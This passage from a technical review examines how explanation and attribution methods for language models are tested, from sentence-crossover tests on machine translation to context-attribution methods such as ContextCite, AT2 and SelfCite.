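| Method | Tokens in rationale, single sentences | Source crossovers expected by chance | Source crossovers found | Found as a share of expected |
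|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 9% |
| Size of the gradient | 10.2 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 13% |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 3.3 | 0.58 | 17% |
| Attention, last layer | 10.8 | 3.4 | 0.63 | 19% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 3.5 | 2.08 | 59% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 13.2 | 4.2 | 6.25 | 149% |

Before this adjustment, the gradient has more than three times as many source crossovers as greedy search, and afterwards about 1.4 times as many. Most of greedy search's lead on this measure could therefore come from its shorter rationales.

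Even the remaining lead is doubtful, because rationales are probably longer in joined text. The clearest evidence is the last method in the table, whose rationales contain an average of 6.25 wrong source tokens and 5.57 wrong target tokens. That total of 11.8 would leave almost no room for relevant tokens in a rationale of 13.2. Longer rationales would have more crossovers by chance, so all the percentages in the last column may be too high, and more so for some methods than others. We would need the rationale lengths from the joined pairs to say whether greedy search or the gradient chooses better tokens.

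Rationale length can't explain the source rates, though. Random rationales as short as the greedy ones would cross over on the source side about 80 per cent of the time, and random ones as long as the gradient's would do so about 97 per cent of the time. The gradient's rationales were longer but crossed over less often, in 6 per cent of cases compared with 9 per cent for greedy search. If anything, the usual comparison overstates how well greedy search does on this measure.

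### How certain are the differences?

Vafa and colleagues report a single number for each result, without a margin of error, but the large differences hardly need one. Multiplying the gradient by the word's representation led to source crossovers in 42 per cent of rationales, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap between that and 9 per cent.

The difference between 9 and 6 per cent is harder to judge. The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent cases, is

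√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Rationales from the same joined pair are not independent, because an awkward sentence may cause crossovers for many of its tokens. If the 1,000 translations have 20 tokens each, there are 20,000 rationales. Treating them all as independent gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points would be about ten standard errors. In the extreme case where all the rationales in a pair behave alike, the sample size is only 500 and the standard error is 1.7 points. Chance could then produce the gap, since it is less than two standard errors.

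The truth is probably somewhere in between. Every method explained the same pairs, so a researcher could easily check by drawing 500 pairs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap. Doing this a thousand times would show how much the gap varies. The result would still cover only one trained model and one pair of languages.

Joining the texts creates another uncertainty. The code generates each translation by always taking the most probable token, so every token was the model's first choice when it had only the right source sentence. In the joined text, the model also reads the other sentence, and T₂ begins in the middle of a translation, so the model's first choice may be a different token.

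The full context then no longer meets the condition for a sufficient rationale. A smaller set of tokens may still meet it, and greedy search may well find one among the words of the right sentence. If a method never finds a set that makes the original token the first choice, it keeps adding tokens until it has used the whole context. The rationale would then include every token of the wrong sentence, and all of them would count as crossovers.

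Greedy search can't often have included the whole wrong source sentence. If that sentence has 20 tokens, a mean of 0.12 wrong source tokens per rationale allows at most 0.6 per cent of rationales to contain all of it. For the gradient multiplied by the word's representation, a crossing rationale contains about 15 wrong source tokens, or three quarters of such a sentence. Many of those rationales may contain nearly every token, in which case the count would reflect the stopping rule as well as a bad ranking.

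In the GPT-2 experiment, Vafa and colleagues kept only the prompts for which the model made the same prediction with and without the distractor. The instructions for reproducing the translation experiment don't include this check. Reporting the crossovers separately for tokens that stayed the model's first choice would show how much the check matters.

### The comparison with word alignments

Vafa and colleagues also compared rationales with human judgments. They used 500 German-English sentence pairs in which people had linked words to their translations, such as "Hund" to "dog", and measured how well the rationales matched these links, which are called word alignments. In this test, the rationales were for the words of the human translations, not the model's own.

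The table from Vafa and colleagues includes the alignment error rate, which is 0 when a rationale matches the human links perfectly. The last column shows how often the first token a method chose was one that people had linked to the translated word.

| Method | Tokens in rationale | Alignment error rate | First token correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 4.9 | 0.78 | 64% |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 0.82 | 66% |
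| Size of the gradient | 10.2 | 0.82 | 63% |
| Attention, last layer | 10.8 | 0.84 | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 13.2 | 0.90 | 40% |

Greedy search has the lowest error rate, but its lead disappears when each method may choose only one token. Averaged attention is then slightly ahead, and the size of the gradient is one point behind. This is the only comparison where every method's rationale has the same length, so it's the best evidence here of how well they rank words. Every method has a high error rate, partly because the rationales contain five to thirteen tokens, while people usually link a word to only one or two others.

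The code's results also include two measures of overlap, intersection over union and F1, which are harder to interpret. Intersection over union is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set, and F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. For any two sets, F1 is at least as high as intersection over union, yet it is lower for all six methods. For greedy search, F1 is 0.24 and intersection over union is 0.40. The two columns therefore can't both follow the usual definitions with the same kind of averaging.

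Agreement with alignments, however it is measured, tests plausibility, because the people who drew the links knew German and English but not what the model did. If the model wrote "the" because the previous English words called for an article, a faithful rationale could contain only English words, and it would get no credit because it left out the German article. Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise argue that alignments in general only approximate how a translation comes about and may not show how information moves through a modern translation model. They also cite studies in which attention weights correlated with alignments but did not reproduce them accurately.

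Unlike the alignment test, the crossover test doesn't depend on judgments about which words belong together, but it is much coarser. If a rationale for "dog" contains "schläft" instead of "Hund", only the alignment test counts an error, because both words are in the right sentence. A method that always marked the first word of the right German sentence, whatever the model was translating, would have no source crossovers.

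## Does a crossover show a bad explanation or a model that reads the wrong sentence?

The crossover count treats every token from the wrong sentence pair as a mistake in the explanation, because the model translated each sentence on its own. But Vafa and colleagues compute the rationales in a later run on the joined text, where the model can read both German sentences. A rationale for "sleeps" explains why the model gives that word a high probability after reading "Der Hund schläft Wir trinken Tee". If "Wir trinken Tee" affects that probability, a faithful explanation should include some of those words.

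Joining sentences may well have an effect, because the translator was trained on single sentence pairs. Word dropout trained it to handle missing words but not to ignore extra ones, so the joined text is also an out-of-distribution input.

### Four possible cases

The model either uses the wrong sentence or ignores it, and the explanation either marks it or doesn't.

| | Explanation marks the wrong sentence | Explanation doesn't mark it |
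|---|---|---|
| Model uses the wrong sentence | Faithful, but counts as an error | Unfaithful, but counts as a success |
| Model ignores the wrong sentence | Unfaithful, and counts as an error | Faithful, and counts as a success |

The count is right unless the model uses the wrong sentence, in which case a method gets a better score by leaving out something that influenced the prediction.

We can work out how much this could matter. Let r be a method's crossover rate and u the share of predictions in which the model uses the wrong sentence. A perfect method would have r = u, not r = 0. For any method, the share of rationales that are wrong about the model lies between two limits:

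|r − u| ≤ share of wrong rationales ≤ r + u

The lower limit applies if the crossovers overlap as much as possible with the predictions where the model used the wrong sentence, and the upper limit applies if they don't overlap at all. The table shows both limits for three of the source crossover rates that Vafa and colleagues found.

| Method | Crossover rate | Wrong rationales if u = 0 | If u = 5% | If u = 10% |
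|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 6% | 6% | 1–11% | 4–16% |
| Greedy rationalization | 9% | 9% | 4–14% | 1–19% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 42% | 42% | 37–47% | 32–52% |

Multiplying the gradient by the word's representation does worst for every value of u shown. We need u to be below 16.5 per cent to conclude from the rates alone that it is worse than greedy search, and below 1.5 per cent to conclude that the size of the gradient is better than greedy search. Vafa and colleagues didn't measure u, so the close comparisons are unsettled. The formula also treats use as all or nothing, although a sentence may change a probability only slightly.

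Greedy search is a special case because it adds "Tee" to the rationale for "sleeps" only if "Tee" raises the probability of "sleeps" more than any other remaining token. A greedy crossover therefore usually reflects a real effect on the model's prediction, but one measured on a fragment of the text. The effect might disappear when the input also includes "Der Hund schläft".

### Evidence that translators mix joined sentences

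Gowda, Gheini and May (2022), in *Checks and Strategies for Enabling Code-Switched Machine Translation*, tested transformers that translate ten Indian languages into English on inputs made by joining two sentences. A small version, trained on 326,000 sentence pairs, scored 22.7 BLEU on single sentences, 14.9 on two consecutive sentences in the same language, and 13.6 on two random sentences, usually in different languages. After training that included randomly joined sentences, the same kind of model scored 22.9 and 22.3 on the two joined-sentence tests, so input length was not the main problem.

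Such a drop shows that the translator handles joined text badly, but it may be leaving out a sentence rather than mixing the two. In one example, a Bengali sentence gave 2022 as the target date for a task, and a Gujarati sentence described government schemes. A larger version of the translator, trained on 9.6 million pairs, produced only the part about the schemes. In the crossover test, the model can't skip a sentence, because the researchers supply the translation and ask only for an explanation of each token. But if the model assigns a higher probability to starting on S₂ than to finishing T₁, the wrong sentence still influences the prediction by lowering the probability of the remaining words of T₁.

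Gowda and colleagues also looked inside the larger translator with a measure they call attention bleed. For each English token, the cross-attention weights over the source tokens add up to 1. Attention bleed is the average share of this weight that goes to the wrong source sentence:

bleed = (weight from T₁ to S₂ + weight from T₂ to S₁) / number of tokens in T₁ and T₂

For example, suppose the attention weights from the six words of "The dog sleeps We drink tea" to the wrong German sentence are 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. These add up to 0.60, and dividing by six gives a bleed of 10 per cent. If the model spread its attention evenly over two sentences of equal length, the bleed would be 50 per cent. Gowda and colleagues use human translations for T₁ and T₂ and average the result over all layers and attention heads.

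For the translator without extra training data, the bleed was 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the test set. After training on joined sentences in any combination of languages, it was 4 to 7 per cent. The table shows results for the larger translator. In it, "same language" means two consecutive sentences, and "random" means two random sentences in any of the ten languages.

| Extra training data | BLEU, single sentences | BLEU, same language | Bleed, same language | BLEU, random | Bleed, random |
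|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 27.8 | 10.6% | 26.1 | 10.3% |
| Joined sentences, same language | 31.3 | 30.4 | 6.2% | 31.1 | 5.2% |
| Joined sentences, any languages | 31.6 | 29.7 | 7.2% | 31.2 | 4.3% |
| Source sentences with random errors | 32.3 | 27.6 | 16.2% | 25.8 | 15.9% |
| English sentences with errors to correct | 31.3 | 27.1 | 8.5% | 25.4 | 8.1% |

Joining sentences during training reduced the bleed and improved the translation of joined text, which suggests the two are connected. But the last two rows don't fit this pattern. Training on source sentences with errors raised the bleed by more than half and barely changed the BLEU scores. Training the model to correct English sentences lowered the bleed but made the translations of joined text slightly worse.

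Attention weights can overstate or understate a position's influence on the output. A weight determines how much of a position's numbers the decoder takes in, but those numbers may be close to zero, or later layers may not use them. Moradi and colleagues, for example, could often remove the largest weight without changing a function word. Bleed can miss an influence because the encoder mixes information between positions. If "schläft" carries some information from "Tee", cross-attention to "schläft" still counts as attention to the right sentence. Bleed also leaves out attention from T₂ to T₁, although T₁ tokens count as target crossovers.

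### Learning to ignore the other sentence

Better evidence comes from training experiments. Nguyen, Murray and Chiang (2021), in *Data Augmentation by Concatenation for Low-Resource Translation*, trained small translation models for four language pairs on single sentences plus randomly joined ones. Adding the joined sentences raised the average BLEU score on single sentences from 27.8 to 28.9. Joining consecutive sentences instead of random ones helped about as much, so the gain didn't come from a meaningful connection between the sentences.

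One of their hypotheses was that an unrelated sentence teaches the model which words not to attend to. To test it, they joined the sentences as before but blocked all attention between them during training. The average score fell by 0.4 points, a little over a third of the gain. They traced the rest to more varied sentence lengths within each training batch and more varied word positions. When they removed all three effects, the score was 28.0, almost back to where it started.

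If training with unrelated text improves even the translation of single sentences, a translation model trained without it has probably not fully learned what to ignore. The model in the crossover test was trained without it, but we can't tell from this how often it used the wrong sentence.

A model trained to translate pairs of sentences doesn't always handle longer inputs well. Lupo, Dinarelli and Besacier (2022), in *Focused Concatenation for Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, trained an English-Russian translator on pairs of consecutive sentences. It lost 9.23 BLEU points when given three sentences at a time and 12.14 when given four. A second version, trained with mistakes in the earlier sentence counting for only 1 per cent of their usual weight, lost 0.68 and 1.06 points. Gowda and colleagues, however, found that training on two joined sentences prepared a model for four about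 as well as training on up to four did. A crossover count from one translator therefore doesn't reliably predict the count the same explanation method would give on another.

### Irrelevant text and large language models

Large language models are trained on many more long inputs, but they can still use the wrong text. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) tested Llama-2 and Tower, a version of Llama-2 with further training for translation. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by a sentence to translate. In one case Tower copied the first example's translation word for word instead of translating the sentence. The paper's attribution method, which traces how information from different tokens mixes from layer to layer, gave the sentence to be translated only about a quarter of the contribution it gave the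 first example's source text.

The model clearly used the first example, so the explanation is right to point there, even though it would count as a failure if we treated the five examples as distractors. Zaranis and colleagues also checked whether a low contribution from the source sentence helps to detect translations unrelated to it. They measured how often such a translation had a lower source contribution than a normal one, where 50 per cent is chance. The result was 97 per cent for Tower from German to English and 89 per cent from English to Russian, but only 52 per cent for Llama-2 from English to Russian. This is probably because most of Tower's unrelated translations were copies of an example, while Llama-2's were not.

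The same attribution method also gave earlier examples more credit than later ones. For Llama-2, the first example received the most credit in over 95 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence of use than the copied translation, because the bias could come from the attribution method or the model. Zaranis and colleagues found that an instruction placed before the examples received little credit, so position alone doesn't explain the pattern.

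A more direct approach is to change the context and see whether the translation changes. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) tested nine language models with three kinds of context: the five preceding sentences with their translations, sentence pairs from a different document, and random tokens. The table gives English-to-German BLEU scores for three of the models.

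| Model | No context | Correct context | Context from another document | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 9 billion parameters | 28.6 | 30.8 | 28.8 | 27.9 |
| TowerInstruct, 13 billion | 28.4 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 20.8 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 1.5 |

Sentences from another document had little effect compared with no context. Random tokens made Llama-2 almost useless, but it scored 20.1 when the prompt explicitly asked it to translate the sentence after the examples. So whether a model uses irrelevant text can depend on the wording of the prompt.

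A stable BLEU score doesn't prove that a model ignores its context, because a few changed words hardly affect the average. Mohammed and Niculae showed this with pronouns. To translate "it" correctly into German or French, a model needs the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, and in their examples that noun is in an earlier sentence. When they replaced only that noun with one of a different gender, the share of correct pronouns fell by about 4 to 8 percentage points in German and 7 to 11 in French. So changing a single earlier word can change a later one, even in models whose overall scores barely depend on the context.

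*Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey, reports that GPT-3.5 translated better with a longer context window. But *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) points to evidence that context doesn't consistently help with words that depend on other sentences, which suggests that translators should use it selectively. Large amounts of irrelevant text can also make translations worse. *Loong* (2026) describes a translation system that selects its own context. When the researchers added 30 to 50 sentences from other documents to the source, two competing systems got steadily worse as the number grew, while theirs stayed largely stable.

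### When the other sentence should matter

In ordinary documents, the correct translation of a sentence often depends on the previous sentence. The German "Sie ist neu" could mean "She is new" or "It is new". After a sentence about a machine ("die Maschine", a feminine noun), "It is new" is correct, and a good explanation of "It" should mark "Maschine". A crossover test on consecutive sentences would penalise this explanation. Even random pairs will sometimes supply a noun that fits a pronoun in the next sentence, and nothing in the input indicates that the researchers joined the sentences at random.

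*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, a method for detecting when a translation model relies on earlier sentences. PECoRe first has the model translate with the context available. It then removes the context, feeds in the same translation and measures how much the model's probabilities change at each token. It explains only the tokens with a large change, by pointing to specific words in the context.

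A translator trained to use context produced the correct French pronoun in 83 per cent of test examples. In 58 per cent, it did so only when the context was available. We can be sure that the context mattered in those cases, whatever result an attribution method gives.

PECoRe also found cases where a translation model misused context. In one text, a sentence about some games starting at 10:00 came just before a sentence with a rugby score of 26-00. Without the context, the model translated the score as "26". With it, the model wrote "26:00", as if it were a time, and PECoRe traced this to the "10:00". The starting time has no bearing on the score, so a crossover count would treat that explanation as an error. But the translation model made the mistake, and anyone trying to fix it would want to know about the "10:00".

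Sarti and colleagues also tried to identify context-dependent tokens by the context's total share of the gradient scores. This worked worse than measuring the change in the probabilities. An attribution method may give the context a large total score for a token that doesn't depend on the context, so a crossover needs a separate check of what the model used.

### Swapping the distractor

One way to check is to replace only the distractor. In an invented example, we want to know whether the second German sentence affects the prediction of "sleeps".

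| Source text | Probability of "sleeps" after "The dog" |
|---|---|
| "Der Hund schläft" | 0.82 |
| "Der Hund schläft Wir trinken Tee" | 0.80 |
| "Der Hund schläft Sie kauft Brot" (she buys bread) | 0.81 |
| "Der Hund schläft Kinder sind müde" (children are tired) | 0.93 |

The sentences about tea and bread make almost no difference, so a rationale that marks "Tee" is probably wrong. The sentence about tired children makes "sleeps" more likely, so a rationale that marks "müde" may be faithful. The model's first choice is "sleeps" in all four cases, so checking only whether the first choice stays the same, as Vafa and colleagues did for their GPT-2 prompts, would miss this influence.

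The replacement sentences should have the same number of tokens as the original. Otherwise the swap can move the remaining text to different positions, which could itself change the prediction. The comparison with the single sentence is also useful, because an effect shared by every distractor would not show up in the swaps. To judge a mark on one word, we would replace just that word, as Mohammed and Niculae did with nouns.

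This control needs little computation. A transformer can calculate the probability of every token in a given translation in one forward pass. With 500 joined pairs and ten replacements for each half, the control would take 10,000 passes, far fewer than greedy search needs to produce the rationales.

Researchers have already tried each part of this on text. Mohammed and Niculae swapped the context and measured translation quality, while Sarti and colleagues removed it and measured the change at each token. Neither group used the results to sort crossovers into errors and faithful explanations. Doing so would let us estimate u and separate the four cases, at least for influences large enough to measure.

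### Blocking the influence

The other option is to prevent the model from using the distractor, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) did for image classifiers in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. An earlier test arranged four images in a grid and checked whether explanations of one class pointed to the right image. It used only images that the classifier recognised on their own with at least 99 per cent confidence. But when two of the images showed different breeds of dog, each could still affect the score for the other's breed. As with joined sentences, the model could answer correctly from one part alone and still use the other parts when they were present.

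Rao and colleagues changed the classifier so that it processed each image separately and gave each its own output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes this as setting the connections from the other images to zero. The other images then can't affect that output, so any credit they receive for it is certainly an error.

On the ordinary grid, gradient methods applied to the input did poorly, and positive scores were nearly as common outside the right image as inside it. After the change, the same methods were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected image is exactly zero. Hiding parts of the image one at a time also worked well, since hiding a disconnected part has no effect. But Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the whole grid, attributed importance to a disconnected image if it showed the same kind of object.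 RISE, which estimates importance from random masks, gave noisy results for about half of the images.

For a translation model, we would block all attention between the two sentence pairs in the encoder, decoder and cross-attention. We would also restart the position numbers and add a start marker before the second translation. The model would then make the same predictions as it does for each sentence alone, so the premise of the crossover test would be true. Nguyen and colleagues blocked attention this way, but only during training, to find out why joined sentences help, and they did not test explanations.

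The blocked version would be a useful check for methods that estimate scores from random samples, such as LIME, which could make the same kind of error as RISE. It would be much less useful for the methods that Vafa and colleagues compared. Gradients and attention weights would be zero for every blocked token, so a ranking by either would put the whole right sentence first, and the rationale would be complete before it reached the wrong sentence. Greedy search could still cross over, but only if every remaining token from the right sentence lowered the probability of the prediction, because it would then pick a blocked token that changed nothing.

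Near-perfect scores in the blocked test also wouldn't settle whether the original crossovers were errors, because a gradient method might give no credit to a blocked sentence and still give too much to a sentence with a tiny influence. Rao and colleagues also note that the test can't measure how well a method distributes credit within the right image. For text, it couldn't show whether "Hund" or "schläft" mattered more for "dog".

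A third option is to keep the explanation method and change the translator. Gowda and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without joined sentences, and we could count crossovers in both. If the rate were much lower in the model trained on joined sentences, the translator would probably be responsible for many of the original crossovers. If the rate stayed at 42 per cent for the gradient multiplied by the word's representation, even though swaps no longer affected the predictions, the explanation method would be at fault.

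## How do the tests work for long answers from current language models?

People who ask a language model about a set of documents usually want to know which document led to a claim in the answer, rather than which tokens led to a single word. Few people would want to read a separate rationale for every token in the answer. For long answers, researchers therefore explain a sentence or the whole answer, and attribute it to whole sentences, paragraphs or documents in the context.

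The tests still keep or remove part of the context, but they need one score for many tokens. The usual choice is the probability that the model would write the original answer word for word after reading the reduced context, C′:

p(answer | C′) = p(token 1 | C′) × p(token 2 | C′, token 1) × …

The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000014. Researchers therefore compare logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

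### Scoring the old answer or generating a new one

After removing part of the context, a researcher can rescore the original answer by feeding it back to the model and measuring how likely its tokens are now. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model write a new answer and check whether it makes the same claim as the original.

Rescoring the original answer after removing part of the input is a different test from generating a new answer. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and the model answers, "The bridge opened in 1932. Since 1932 it has carried trams." If we remove the sentence from the document and rescore this answer, the first "1932" becomes unlikely, but the second stays likely because the model can read the first one in the answer. If we were explaining only the answer's second sentence, the document's evidence for the date would look unnecessary.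 If the model generated a new answer without that evidence, the date might not appear at all.

Conversely, the original wording can become less likely even though the model still makes the same claim. For example, it might now write "It was inaugurated in 1932", because it learned the date in training.

To explain a particular answer, Nguyen recommends rescoring it, since a new answer is a different output. Generating a new answer is closer to what a user would experience, but it requires a judge to decide whether the two texts make the same claim, and several attempts if the model picks its words partly at random.

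### Which tokens may receive credit

The second "1932" raises a further problem, because the model's own words are also part of its input. Nguyen's Attribution Contract is a list of five things to state before computing any scores: the quantity to explain (such as a log-probability), what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the tokens that may receive credit. The table shows three such contracts for the translation of "The dog is black".

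| Question | Output explained | May receive credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict the next word? | "noir" | The English prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
| Which words of the prompt explain that word? | "noir" | The English prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Which words of the prompt explain the translation? | "Le chien est noir" | The English prompt | The French translation |

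Fixed words remain in the input but can't receive credit. Under the first contract, integrated gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est", which is reasonable, since those words make a French adjective likely. Under the second, most of it goes to "black".

Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using a small open model and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token could receive credit, 29 per cent went to the model's own earlier words, 25 per cent to the question, 10 per cent to the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the question) and 36 per cent to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading these scores as an explanation of how the question led to the answer. For example, if a summary contains an invented detail, most of the credit may go to the words just before it, but that doesn't show that the source document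 played no part.

Deleting the scores of the generated words and keeping the rest doesn't fix this. When Nguyen held those words fixed and recomputed the scores, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Explaining a token's probability instead of its log-probability also reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between the two lists (1 would mean the same order).

A fair test should therefore alter only the tokens that may receive credit and measure the quantity that the scores were meant to explain. In a deletion test that followed this rule for the first contract, Nguyen's rankings beat random ones for 91 per cent of the tokens explained. So although the scores mislead a reader about the question, they are quite good at identifying which tokens helped the model predict the next word.

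### From random removals to scores

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) assigns credit only to the supplied context, usually sentence by sentence. For each run of the model, it removes each sentence with a probability of one half and recalculates the probability p of the original answer. It converts p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits a formula that predicts this value by adding up a score for each sentence still present. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, sets most scores to zero, which allows the method to work with few runs because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

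Random removals can find evidence that removing one sentence at a time would miss, such as when two sentences support the same answer with the probabilities from the earlier "Paris" and "France" example.

| Sentences present | Probability of the answer | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Only the first | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| Only the second | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

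If all four cases are equally common, a sentence's score is the average of the last column when the sentence is present minus the average when it is absent (ignoring the LASSO penalty). The first sentence gets 2.5 and the second gets 2.6. Scoring each sentence by removing only that sentence from the full text would give 0.2 and 0.3. The formula can't show that the two sentences are interchangeable, so it predicts that removing the first would lower the value by 2.5, when it actually lowers it by 0.2.

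Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in two ways. They remove the top one, three or five sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the original statement falls. They also remove random sets of sentences and check whether the scores predict which removals lower it most. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time, in tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two sets of questions and one of news summaries. Attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi.

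Which method scores better depends partly on the test. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, a fast approximation to removing one source at a time. With Qwen3-8B, ContextCite better predicted the effects of random removals on all three main datasets, but removing AttriBoT's top source always caused the larger fall. Each method did better on the test that resembled how it computes scores.

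### Faster methods and a comparison

ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for each answer it explains. Its successor, AT2, replaces these runs with attention weights that the model has already computed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that some attention heads are more useful than others. For a statement that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head of Phi-3.5-mini put high weights on those three distances in the context, while two others put high weights on unrelated words.

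AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head h, and adds up the weighted attention from the answer to a source s:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × attentionₕ(answer, s)

AT2 learns the coefficients by making 32 random removals in each of 2,000 examples and fitting the scores to the resulting probabilities. That takes 64,000 runs, but AT2 then explains a new answer in less than half the time of one ordinary run. After about 2,030 answers, it has used less computation in total than a method that makes 32 runs per answer. It performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with a substantial number of removals, and consistently beat gradients and the plain average of all heads, even when it had learned from a different kind of task. It also worked when the sources were sentences of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

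*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) computes scores without removing any input or training anything. It splits the numbers at each position into one part per input token, then carries the parts through the network with the attention weights and neuron activations frozen at their original values. The parts always add up to the original numbers, so every token gets a definite share of the output.

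Hong and colleagues compared DePass with three gradient methods and three attention methods on Llama-2-13B, using factual sentences and sentences in which the model has to name the right person. Masking DePass's top tokens reduced the probability of the right answer substantially more than masking the other methods' top tokens. When they kept only the top tokens, all the methods performed similarly. They think this is partly because most methods rank the decisive tokens near the top.

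The score uses the absolute change in probability, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as much as a fall from 0.4 to 0.2. A method could therefore score well by finding words that made the right answer less likely. The test also evaluates explanations of only the next token, so the results may not carry over to long answers.

### Rewarding citations that pass both tests

Many assistants now add citations to their answers. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the tests of necessity and sufficiency to train a model to cite better. If C is the full context, E the cited sentences and r a statement in the answer, the two scores are:

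drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The reward is their sum. The full context cancels out, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The cancellation saves a run but loses information. In this invented example, two citations for the same statement earn equal rewards.

| Citation | log p, full context | log p, cited text only | log p, cited text removed | Drop | Hold | Reward |
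|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | −2 | −4 | −7 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

Citation A is fully sufficient. With only citation B, the statement becomes about seven times less likely, but removing B causes a larger drop in the statement's likelihood, which offsets this.

Chuang and colleagues started with a model of 8 billion parameters that already wrote citations. For each statement they sampled ten alternative citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised the average F1 score for citations from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the better citations gave 77.9, and combining training with sampling gave 79.1. On one set of questions, choosing citations by necessity alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by sufficiency alone to 67.0, and by the sum of the two scores to 68.8. The two scores therefore seem to contribute different information.

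Citing more text easily increases the reward, since removing a longer citation leaves less evidence in the remaining text. Chuang and colleagues excluded most citations of over 384 tokens. They also padded the rejected citations in the training data with random nearby sentences, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer longer ones. Without the padding, average citation length grew from 105.7 to 152.9 tokens and F1 fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

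For the F1 scores, GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether the cited sentences supported the statement. This doesn't measure faithfulness, because a sentence can support a statement that the answering model got from somewhere else. A faithful citation can also fail this check, because a sentence that the model misread can cause an error without supporting it. The results show that rewarding reliance on the cited text also produces citations that are better for checking an answer.

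### Tests when only the text is visible

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that rescoring requires, so Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) generated new text instead in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They gave models lists of facts about a person and asked for a biography based only on those facts. To test an explanation of one sentence in the biography, they had the model write again from only the marked facts, and then from only the others. A separate language model scored, from 0 to 1, whether each new text still supported the original sentence.

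Their own method, ESCI, trains a small network on a model's prompts and responses to recognise which sentences belong together. They also adapted LIME to whole sentences and included a simple baseline that looks for shared words. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Because this model is open, they could also rescore the original sentence, and the last column shows the corresponding difference.

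| Who or what marked the facts | Support from the marked facts | Support from the other facts | Difference | Difference when rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Llama itself, when asked | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| Shared words | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.180 |

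Marking the facts that share words with the original sentence is by far the best method under rescoring, but it is one of the weakest on the same marked facts when Llama writes new text. Rescoring measures how likely the original sentence's exact wording is, and a fact containing the same words makes that wording likely.

The differences depend partly on how many facts each method marks. Random choice deliberately marked few, so the remaining facts usually contained the evidence.

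Even without the marked facts, Llama still wrote texts with support scores of around 0.5. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a model can write plausible text about a person from what it learned in training. The scoring may also contribute. The judge could rate a text as neither supporting nor contradicting the original sentence, but the researchers dropped that option and compared only the other two. A biography that leaves out somebody's birthplace could then get a middling score even if the model remembered nothing about the person.

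### Answers from memory

Facts that a model memorized during training are a problem for every test in this section. If a model has memorized that Paris is the capital of France, its answer will stay the same when we remove a document containing that fact, so the document fails the necessity test. An irrelevant document would pass the sufficiency test, because the model can answer correctly whatever the document contains.

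The result resembles the one for two interchangeable sentences, but removing the whole context helps to tell them apart.

| Answer without the marked text | Answer without any context | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | The model can answer from memory, so the test reveals little |
| Stays | Changes | The remaining text contains enough evidence |
| Changes | Changes | The model needed the marked text |
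| Changes | Stays | The remaining text led the model away from what it remembered |

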